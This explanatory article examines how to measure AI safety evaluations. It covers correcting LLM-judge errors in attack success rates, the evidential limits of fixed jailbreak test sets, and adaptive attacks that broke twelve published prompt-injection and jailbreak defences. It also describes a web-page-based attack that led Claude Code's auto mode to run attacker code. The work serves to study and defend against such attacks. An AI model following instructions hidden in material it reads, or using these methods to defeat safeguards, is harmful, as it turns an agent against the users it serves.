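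The last row matters because the tester sampled one in six flagged responses but only one in 44 passed responses. Without weighting for that difference, the tester would get two badly wrong figures for the judge, a 97% detection rate (124 of 128 harmful responses) and a specificity of 72%.

Timm and colleagues' error rates are unweighted counts from a balanced sample. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they drew 400 responses, balanced between those the judge had flagged and those it had passed. The judge missed 58 of the 246 successful jailbreaks in the sample, which gives the published 23.6%. In a run where the judge flagged far fewer than half of the responses, passed responses would make up more of the total than they do in the sample, and the share of jailbreaks missed could be considerably higher. How much higher depends on how many of the extra passed responses are plain refusals.

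Most of the uncertainty also comes from the passed pile. Four harmful responses in a sample of 200 are compatible with a true share of about 0.8% to 5%, or roughly 70 to 440 missed cases across 8,800 responses. The tester would learn more from labeling another 200 passed responses than another 200 flagged ones.

### Correcting a reported rate

A full audit of every run would be expensive. More often, a tester knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity from an earlier audit and wants to correct the ASR from a new run. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It starts from the earlier formula for the ASR. With the terms that contain the true rate α collected, that formula reads

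ASR = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × α + (1 − specificity)

and solving for α gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

α = (ASR + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a reported ASR of 12%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected estimate is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. The numerator subtracts the 5% of responses that the judge would wrongly flag if every response were harmless. Dividing by 0.75 scales the result up, because the judge misses some harmful responses and because the subtraction treats every response as harmless when some are not.

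Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. In this example the precision is 62%, so the result is 7.5%, the share of responses that are harmful and that the judge caught. It leaves out another 1.9% of responses that are harmful but that the judge missed. The shortcut works well for the classifier Gao had in mind, which missed under 3% of the harm, but Gao notes that it does not correct for low recall. Precision also changes with the base rate, so a figure from an earlier run may not apply to a new one.

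The Rogan–Gladen estimate can depend heavily on specificity. If specificity is 0.90 instead of 0.95, the estimate drops from 9.3% to 2.9%, because false alarms could then account for 10 of the 12 reported percentage points. Lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 changes the estimate much less, raising it from 9.3% to 10.8%. Security tests usually involve far more harmless responses than harmful ones, so a small error in specificity affects many more labels than an equal error in sensitivity.

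If the reported rate is lower than the judge's false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of scientific peer review, with a model judge whose specificity was 0.968, or a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the reported rate fell below 3.2%. A zero obtained this way means that false alarms could explain everything the judge flagged, though there may still have been real cases.

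### The audit's own uncertainty

A sensitivity of 0.80 is itself an estimate from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate that takes this into account:

Var = [ ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + α² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here n is the number of responses the judge graded, m₀ is the number of harmless responses in the audit, and m₁ is the number of harmful ones. "Sens" and "spec" stand for sensitivity and specificity.

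In the example with 10,000 responses, treating the judge's error rates as known exactly gives a 95% interval of 8.5% to 10.2%. If the rates are estimated from an audit of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the interval widens to between 4.0% and 14.7%. About 94% of the variance then comes from uncertainty about specificity. Having the judge grade a million responses would barely narrow the interval, because that reduces only the first term of the variance.

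The division of labels between harmless and harmful responses therefore matters. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot audit of about ten responses of each kind, then using a rule to divide the remaining labels. Under this rule, the example needs nearly four harmless responses for every harmful one. Dividing the same 200 labels this way would narrow the interval from 5.3 points either side to about 4.5.

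The method is unsuitable for weak judges because its variance formula divides by the square of Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. At a J of 0.2, dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 25.

Correcting a judge's figures can give a worse estimate than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the correction with taking the share of harmful responses in a random human-labelled sample of the same size. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction does better only if both exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the responses are harmful. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met this standard, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

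### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to sharpen them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many predictions from a machine-learning system and a few trustworthy measurements. Applied to a security test, it works as follows:

1. The judge grades a large set of responses. Suppose it flags 12% of 10,000.
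2. People label a further random sample from the same run, and the judge grades that sample too. Suppose people find 19 of 200 responses harmful (9.5%) and the judge flags 25 (12.5%).
3. The tester calculates the judge's average error on the sample, which is 12.5% − 9.5%, or 3 percentage points too high.
4. The tester subtracts that error from the rate in the large set: 12% − 3% = 9%.
5. The interval combines the uncertainty of both parts. It is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(σ²(judge − human)/200 + σ²(judge)/10,000), where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets.

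The method requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of the material in question. The tester does not have to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity, or assume anything about why the judge errs.

This correction gives a narrower interval than human labels alone when the judge has graded many more responses than people have and the difference between the judge's label and the human one varies less than the human labels do. A fairly accurate judge meets the second condition when harm is common, but may not when harm is rare. Suppose only 1% of responses are harmful and the judge, as before, correctly labels 80% of harmful responses and 95% of harmless ones. It will then mislabel about 5% of all responses, five times the share that are harmful, and the interval will be more than twice as wide as the one from human labels alone.

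A tuned version avoids this problem. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The tester uses the data to calculate the value that makes the interval narrowest, so a poor judge gets little weight and doesn't make the estimate worse. In the case with 1% harm, λ comes out at about 0.14, and the interval is only about 5% narrower than with human labels alone.

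The next table applies each method to the same 200 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. It assumes that people and the judge both called 15 of the 200 responses harmful. The intervals are approximate.

| Method | Estimated true rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | 11.4% to 12.6% |
| Human labels alone | 9.5% | 5.4% to 13.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.8% | 4.1% to 13.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.0% | 5.3% to 12.7% |
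| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 9.2% | 6.1% to 12.3% |

Using the judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval because the calculation assumes every label is correct, and that interval excludes all the other estimates. Among the methods that use human labels, the tuned version gives the narrowest interval. The tester would need about 340 human labels to match it without a judge, so the judge saves a useful but modest amount of labeling. None of the methods shows whether this system meets a 10% limit.

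Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and about 40 to 50 human labels at a time. The judges often disagreed with the voters, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the original method. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost uninformative. Predicting which answer people will prefer is a different task from recognising harm, and a good safety judge would narrow all of these intervals.

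### When the old labels no longer fit

These results favour the tuned method, but Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference, tuned or not, gives wrong estimates if the share of harmful responses differs between the labelled sample and the new run.

Suppose a tester audited the judge last month on a set of responses, half of them harmful. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the judge flagged 42.5% of them, which was 7.5 points too low. This month it flags 12% of a new set. Adding 7.5 points gives 19.5%, more than double the true rate of 9.3%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 9.3% because it uses the judge's separate error rates on harmful and harmless responses, which have not changed.

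That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change, and they often differ between target models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from tests of academic knowledge, where the correct answers are known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval entirely below zero. The uncorrected figures put Gemma 13 points behind, so the correction increased the error.

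Separate human labels for each model only partly solved the problem. With them, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 14 points. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

In a security test, a judge's rate of missed harm is hardest to measure separately for the safest models, because they produce few successful jailbreaks for it to miss. Timm and colleagues' labellers read 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after relabelling, found no successful jailbreaks. Their figure for missed harm therefore comes entirely from Grok and Gemini, and nobody knows whether the judge would miss a jailbreak of Claude more or less often. The human labels are still useful without any correction, since no successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of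 up to nearly 4%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method, which includes the judge's error rates in the estimation and can let them vary between kinds of output. The method still needs some evidence about how large those errors are.

The choice therefore depends mostly on where the labels came from. If people have labelled a random sample of the current run, the tuned method is better. If the tester has only an older audit, the Rogan–Gladen correction is more defensible, provided the target model and attacks are similar and the judge is good. Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing a corrected figure report the method, the number of labels, the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and whether several models shared the same labels.

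### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but at low rates even a few labelling mistakes can change the result. Suppose Timm and colleagues' judge reported an attack success rate of 3%, and a tester corrected it with the judge's published error rates without adjusting them. The error rates from before the relabelling, which changed 18 of 600 labels, give an estimate of 0.1%, and the rates from afterwards give 1.0%.

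People usually agree on whether a response is harmful. Agreement between annotators was 97% in *RAG-Safety-Bench* and 89% in *EUDAIMONIA*. Agreement will be higher where most responses are plain refusals.

Expert review leaves some cases unsettled because subject experts can disagree. For the more technical half of the leaderboard's requests, Timm and colleagues asked two experts to rate each one on whether it made scientific sense, whether it went beyond ordinary legitimate uses, and whether someone could reword it innocently. The experts agreed closely on most subjects but partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures and materials have industrial and educational uses. The judge's false-alarm rate was also highest for chemistry, at 7.6%, but that is only 5 of 66 responses.

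These experts rated the requests. The people who labelled the responses were experienced in red teaming but were not chemists or biologists. Their kappa of 0.80 shows that they applied the written definition consistently, but not that a chemist would have agreed with them about which responses would help an attacker.

When experts disagree, a single reference label records the outcome of a rule, such as a majority vote or a senior reviewer's decision. Rewriting the definition helps if it is vague, and discussion helps if one expert knows something the other doesn't. But two well-informed chemists may still differ over whether a partial procedure would help an attacker, and then the tester should keep both labels. Suppose both experts call 14 of 200 responses harmful, and only one calls another 8 harmful. The rate is 7% if both experts must agree and 11% if one is enough. With a release limit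 of 10%, the decision depends on which rule the developer chose, and reporting a single figure of 9% would hide that.

The results of human review also depend on which experts do it. *EuroExec* (2026), a study in which experts assessed models' answers to business problems, acknowledges that a different group of evaluators would have produced different numbers.

### An annotator misled like the judges

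Human labels are most valuable where people and models make different mistakes. Gao's audit provides a little evidence that they don't always do so. Gao took responses that judges had correctly labelled harmful and added harmless material around them, without changing the harmful text. Adding one sentence of refusal at the front changed between 39% and 88% of the three general models' correct verdicts.

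To confirm that the responses were still harmful, two annotators independently labelled a random sample of 80 whose verdicts had changed. They agreed on 75. Gao reviewed the other five and found that all still contained the harmful content. In two of the five, the refusal sentence had misled the annotator who thought the response harmless, as it had misled the judges.

Two mistakes in 80 is a low rate for responses that had all fooled a judge, so people were clearly much harder to fool. But the audit had little chance of detecting the opposite mistake, labelling a harmless response as harmful, because nearly every response in the sample was harmful. An annotator who labelled everything harmful would have scored almost perfectly. The training examples for which Gao reports results were also harmful, and the annotators recognised 12 of 12 and 11 of 12.

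Still, both mistakes were in the same direction as the judges'. If tired reviewers skim many responses and rely on the opening lines, the audit will overstate the judge's sensitivity, and the corrected ASR will be too low. An auditor can test for this by mixing in some responses with known labels, including harmful ones that open with a refusal and harmless ones that open with enthusiasm.

### Cost and exposure

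Human review is slow. Mu notes that expert evaluation is costly and hard to extend to studies with thousands of responses. Timm and colleagues' audit needed 720 labels before the second round. At five minutes each, those labels would take 60 hours, while a judge can grade the same responses in minutes. According to *EuroExec*, adding newer models to a study also becomes less feasible as the organisation loses access to the experts who took part, unless it repeats the whole exercise.

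Stored human labels can reduce the work of checking a new judge, since no one has to reread the labeled responses. Testing a new target model requires fresh human labels for at least a sample of its responses, to show whether the judge's old error rates still apply.

Reviewers also have to read material that can include instructions for violence or descriptions of abuse, and some of it may be dangerous to circulate. Gao told the annotators in advance what they would read, made participation voluntary and let them stop at any time. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report and offer the full version only to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers.

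If reviewers use their right to stop to skip the responses they find most disturbing, the labelled sample will contain too little harm and the corrected ASR will be too low. The auditor should record every skipped response and give it to another willing reviewer instead of replacing it with a new response. Labelling more of the responses that the judge passed would help the estimate most, and would also be easiest on reviewers, because only 2% of the passed responses in the audit of 400 above were harmful, compared with 62% of the flagged ones.

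## What do adaptive attacks show that a fixed test set cannot?

Human labels can correct a judge's mistakes, but the corrected attack success rate (ASR) still describes only the attacks in the test. Many tests use a fixed set of prompts, so a system can resist every one of them and still fail against an attack that the set leaves out. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries something, sees how the system's defence responds and adjusts the next attempt.

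### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system gives no harmful response to any of n prompts. An unsafe system might also have passed, by luck. If it responds harmfully to a share p₁ of such prompts, and the prompts are independent, its chance of a clean result is (1 − p₁)ⁿ. For a safer system with a lower harm rate p₀, the chance is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe:

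likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result (no harmful responses) provides on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used collection called AdvBench. If a harm rate of 0.1% is unsafe and 0.05% is acceptable, the unsafe system has a 59% chance of a clean result and the acceptable one has a 77% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. A clean result would lower a 50% probability that the system is unsafe to about 44%, which is almost no evidence.

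The same 520 prompts provide much stronger evidence when harm is more common. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a system passes by luck.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
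| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Keeping the chance of a false clean result below 5% does not bring the probability that the system is unsafe below 5%. With 299 prompts, a system with an acceptable rate of 0.5% would get a clean result only 22% of the time. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.22, which lowers a 50% probability that the system is unsafe to 18%. Cutting the odds tenfold would take a clean result on 458 prompts.

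A single failure can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an unsafe system gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time and a safer one 0.05%. One harmful response in 520 then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 1.54. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result multiplies those odds by 0.15, which favors the safer system, because a system with a 1% rate would usually produce about five harmful responses. This reasoning applies only to claims about rates. One reproduced case is strong evidence that a system can produce a particular dangerous output. If that output is rare, finding no failures is almost no evidence that the system can't produce it.

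The judge's errors also affect how many prompts a tester needs. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful responses, a true rate of 1% shows up as 0.8%, and the tester needs 373 prompts instead of 299 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. False alarms can also make a clean result look like a failure, so people need to check any responses the judge flags.

Kaur's calculations also assume that the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

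### Where a larger fixed test stops helping

A tester could answer some of this with more prompts, but only up to a point. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean result on as many prompts as the tester can afford. This gives a lowest harm rate that the test can usefully address:

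lowest rate ≈ −ln(τ) / [N × (1 − r)]

N is the largest number of prompts the tester can run, r is the acceptable harm rate divided by the unsafe one, and τ is the likelihood ratio the tester wants a clean result to reach. With 100,000 prompts, an acceptable rate half the unsafe one and a modest aim of halving the odds that the system is unsafe (τ = 0.5), the lowest unsafe rate the test can address is about 1.4 harmful responses per 100,000. For a tenfold cut in the odds, it is about 4.6 per 100,000. If the unsafe rate is lower, even a perfect score on all 100,000 prompts doesn't reduce the odds by the intended amount.

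Kaur concludes that current fixed tests are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. It is unclear which harms are that rare. Kaur notes that nobody has reliable rates for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the argument about rare harms applies there only if such help is in fact rare. How much evidence a developer needs also depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the system is considered equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, τ should be 0.01. A clean result then requires 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%.

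A stricter scoring rule can make a rare harm easier to measure. If the judge also counts partial help, the rate of counted events rises and a smaller test can bound it. But this changes the claim being tested from "the system rarely gives complete instructions" to "the system rarely gives even partial help", and a system may fail the second while satisfying the first.

Adding more prompts of the same kind also does not show how the system handles different kinds of attack. A clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate for the kind of prompts tested, but not for other kinds unless there is reason to think the system treats them alike. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Those messages came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison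 does not show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks.

### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

The same formula applies to an adaptive attack if p₁ is the chance that the attack succeeds against an unsafe system and p₀ is the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. The gap between the two is then what matters. The table uses Kaur's illustrative success rates, not measurements of real attacks. Each row describes one campaign, meaning a complete attempt to break a system.

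| Chance of success against an unsafe system | Chance of success against a safe system | Likelihood ratio if the campaign fails | Likelihood ratio if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

All three campaigns have the same high success rate against unsafe systems, but only the one in the top row is much use. When it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to lower the odds as much, if unsafe systems gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. The campaign in the bottom row succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems, so its result doesn't help distinguish them. This can happen when the tester counts any answer other than a refusal as a success, because even a safe system will give some harmless answers.

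An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the attacks worked, but it does not measure how often they would have worked on a safe system. A red team that raises its ASR by switching to easier targets or loosening its definition of success may make its results less informative.

In an adaptive attack, someone who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last response, has carried out one trial, because the messages are not independent. A second trial requires a different person or a fresh run of the software, with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur considers the method most likely to be misused in the tester's favour by counting every message as a trial.

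### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model reads while working for someone else. For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. Those original tests used fixed attacks or general-purpose ones that took no account of the defence.

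The researchers used four kinds of attacker: a method that needs access to the target model's internal calculations, a language model trained through trial and error, an automated search that improved on its most promising attempts, and people. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Each automated method repeatedly generated an attempt, scored the result and used the score to choose the next one.

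The table shows results on AgentDojo, a test in which models carry out office tasks with tools. The fixed attack used one standard template, and the adaptive attack used the automated search, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt wording) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
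| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt wording) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini in every row, including the one with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences and then ran that test would have seen no successful attacks and might have credited the defence. The adaptive attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of the same scenarios.

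The pattern was similar for defences that train the model on known attacks. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. An attacker model had a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests against a defence called Circuit Breakers.

PIGuard did best of the filters, but with it in place Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks a lot of legitimate work will also block some attacks, so a security test should report how much of each the filter blocks.

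These results do not show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone and left out designs in which the model settles its plan before it reads untrusted material. Those designs suit only some tasks, but most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them. The team also assumed an attacker with ample computing power, because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so the success rates are poor estimates of what a casual attacker would achieve.

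The automated attackers sometimes scored high without actually succeeding, but the researchers say they checked all the attacks by hand to rule this out.

### Two results for Claude Code's auto mode

Two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gave very different results in the summer of 2026. The agent can run commands on a user's computer, and in auto mode a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether each action may go ahead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times on each of three Claude models in auto mode. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as leaking private data. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded.

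Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then used them on every system under test without adapting them. Success rates still differed between some systems. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer and in 19.03% without it.

They show much less about what auto mode adds to Claude. With no permission checks, the latest Claude models yielded in only 0.09% of attempts on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. If the attempts were independent and auto mode made no difference, there would still have been roughly a 14% chance of seeing no successes, so the zero is stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier.

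The 720 attempts also contain only 72 different scenarios. If all 720 attempts were independent, seeing zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. If ten runs of one scenario mostly give the same result, 72 is the better sample size, and up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still succeed. Neither limit applies to attacks of a different kind.

In late August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) described a test of that result. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, wanted to see how the 0.00% would hold up against an attack designed for the product. The attack started from a request to summarise a web page and led Claude Code to run code of Rehberger's choosing. He ran three variants five times each, and *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports three, three and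 four successes.

The samples are small. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, though even 28% is far above zero. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Cornelißen also reports that another researcher had succeeded in six of ten runs with an unrelated attack two weeks earlier, which makes it less likely that Rehberger had found the only gap.

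Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. The 0.00% is the success rate across 72 prepared scenarios, and the 60% to 80% is the success rate of an attack that someone developed until it worked. The tests also used different kinds of attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. A larger set of ordinary prompt injections might therefore have missed it as well. The criteria for success differed too, since Rehberger counted running the attacker's code as a success even though the demonstration did no damage.

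The attack also exposed one safeguard interfering with another, which a count of successful attacks would not have recorded. In a few runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", according to Cornelißen. Rehberger paraphrases the company as replying that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. In its announcement, Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Rehberger attributes a broader claim to Boris Cherny of Anthropic, that layered defences could reduce prompt injection on unseen attacks to approximately zero. The commissioned test supports that claim only for attacks like the ones it used.

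None of this shows that auto mode is worse than asking the user. In a separate experiment that Anthropic reports, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. A developer needs that comparison to choose between the two, but Rehberger's attack matters to anyone deciding whether to let the agent work unattended on a computer full of passwords.

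Anthropic also describes an exercise that combines the two approaches, in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode and shared some of its successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks it had kept back. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks make this result convincing, because a developer can always block the particular attacks it has seen.

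### People and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario independently and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The six-point lead amounts to about two scenarios, so the competition does not show that a skilled person beats the search.

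An average over all submissions can be misleading. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, yet the participants defeated every challenge in the competition. Many submissions came from beginners or from people sending the same thing repeatedly. A defender can't rely on a low average if one participant finds an attack that others can copy.

Against some models, submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without one. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 43.7% of the time with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. The defence may have made the model easier to attack, but the difference could equally reflect who tried each challenge and how hard they worked.

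Automated attacks are cheaper to repeat than human ones. Where the automated search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before its first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. A developer can rerun the search after every change to the system, which would be impractical with hundreds of people. People also write attacks more slowly, though their cost per attempt is hard to compare with a machine's. The search tried many languages, formats and disguises, but the researchers noticed no strategy that was completely new.

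### Harms that nobody put on the list

The organisers of that contest chose the tasks for both sides. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that such contests measure only how thoroughly an attacker searches a given list of harms. An automated attacker may well search the list better and more cheaply than people do, but nothing in its task would lead it to identify harms missing from the list.

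Gaikwad compares this with the early study of bank security, when cryptographers concentrated on the mathematics of their codes. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty installation, poor procedures and human error. Better mathematical analysis of the codes would not have found those weaknesses.

Gaikwad put 75 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The judge, a small version of Llama Guard, labelled none of the 75 English responses unsafe, but it labelled 35 of the 375 responses in the other languages unsafe (9.3%), including at least five in each language.

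The experiment is suggestive, but no speaker of the languages checked the labels. If the judge wrongly flagged about 9% of non-English responses, that error alone would produce the whole difference. The 375 responses also come from the same 75 requests, so they are less independent than the statistical test assumes. And because Gaikwad translated an existing list, the result concerns languages that English tests omit and does not directly test the larger claim that people from other backgrounds will think of harms missing from the list.

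That claim is still plausible, and Rehberger's attack is one case where a person went outside the category a test had covered. Gaikwad proposes reporting how well an attacker searches a stated list of harms separately from how quickly new kinds of harm are added to it. Automation suits the search, but finding new kinds of harm takes people who know how and where others will use the system. A developer planning to offer a chatbot in Nigeria, for example, would learn more from letting a Yoruba speaker explore it freely than from another ten thousand variations on English prompts.

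### How instructions shape what a red team finds

Even people who can choose their own attacks start from instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, the range of harms, and whether they contained examples or defined harm. Some were little more than an instruction to make the AI behave badly, while others described one named risk in hundreds of words.

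The researchers then varied the instructions while keeping the attacker the same. They rewrote five real sets of instructions for every combination of three areas of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the responses.

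| Feature of the instructions | ASR |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad area of harm / narrower area / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the subject and the target model. When the instructions described physical harm broadly, 13.9% of attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded. When they named a specific harm, such as making a poison, 5.3% did. Overall, a typical change in the area of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, not far below the 1.31 for a typical change of target model. If an exercise finds little harm in some area, the result may therefore reflect its instructions as much as the system.

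The evidence is firmer for the area of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers assigned these themselves and could isolate their effects. It is weaker for examples and definitions, which came with the five original sets of instructions, so any other difference between those sets could explain part of the result. The attackers were language models following instructions written for people, who might react differently. The main patterns still held when a stronger model wrote the attacks.

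A higher ASR is also not always a better result. Broad instructions let an attacker settle for milder harms, which count the same as severe ones under the judge's pass mark. If even a safe system would allow the milder harms, the instructions raise the ASR without making the exercise better at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them, because an ASR can't be interpreted without them.

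### What a failed campaign is worth

A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. If Rehberger's attack works, the safeguard has a gap, regardless of who found it or how long that took. The success rate doesn't measure how often harm occurs in real use, which depends on how many attackers discover the method, how many users they reach and whether another measure, such as running the agent in an isolated environment, limits the damage.

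When a campaign fails, the reader needs to know how strong the attempt was. A week's work by an expert who knows the defence is a much stronger test than an hour's work by a volunteer. Knowledge of the defence also affects the result. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 76% of scenarios against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B without details of how the defence worked, and in 95% with full details. The human competitors did not know whether a defence was present.

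The most useful check is a positive control, which Kaur describes as a reference model known to be capable of the harm. The red team attacks this model under the same conditions as the target, and the team's success rate estimates p₁, the chance that it would break an unsafe system. A developer could make a reference model by removing some of the target's safeguards.

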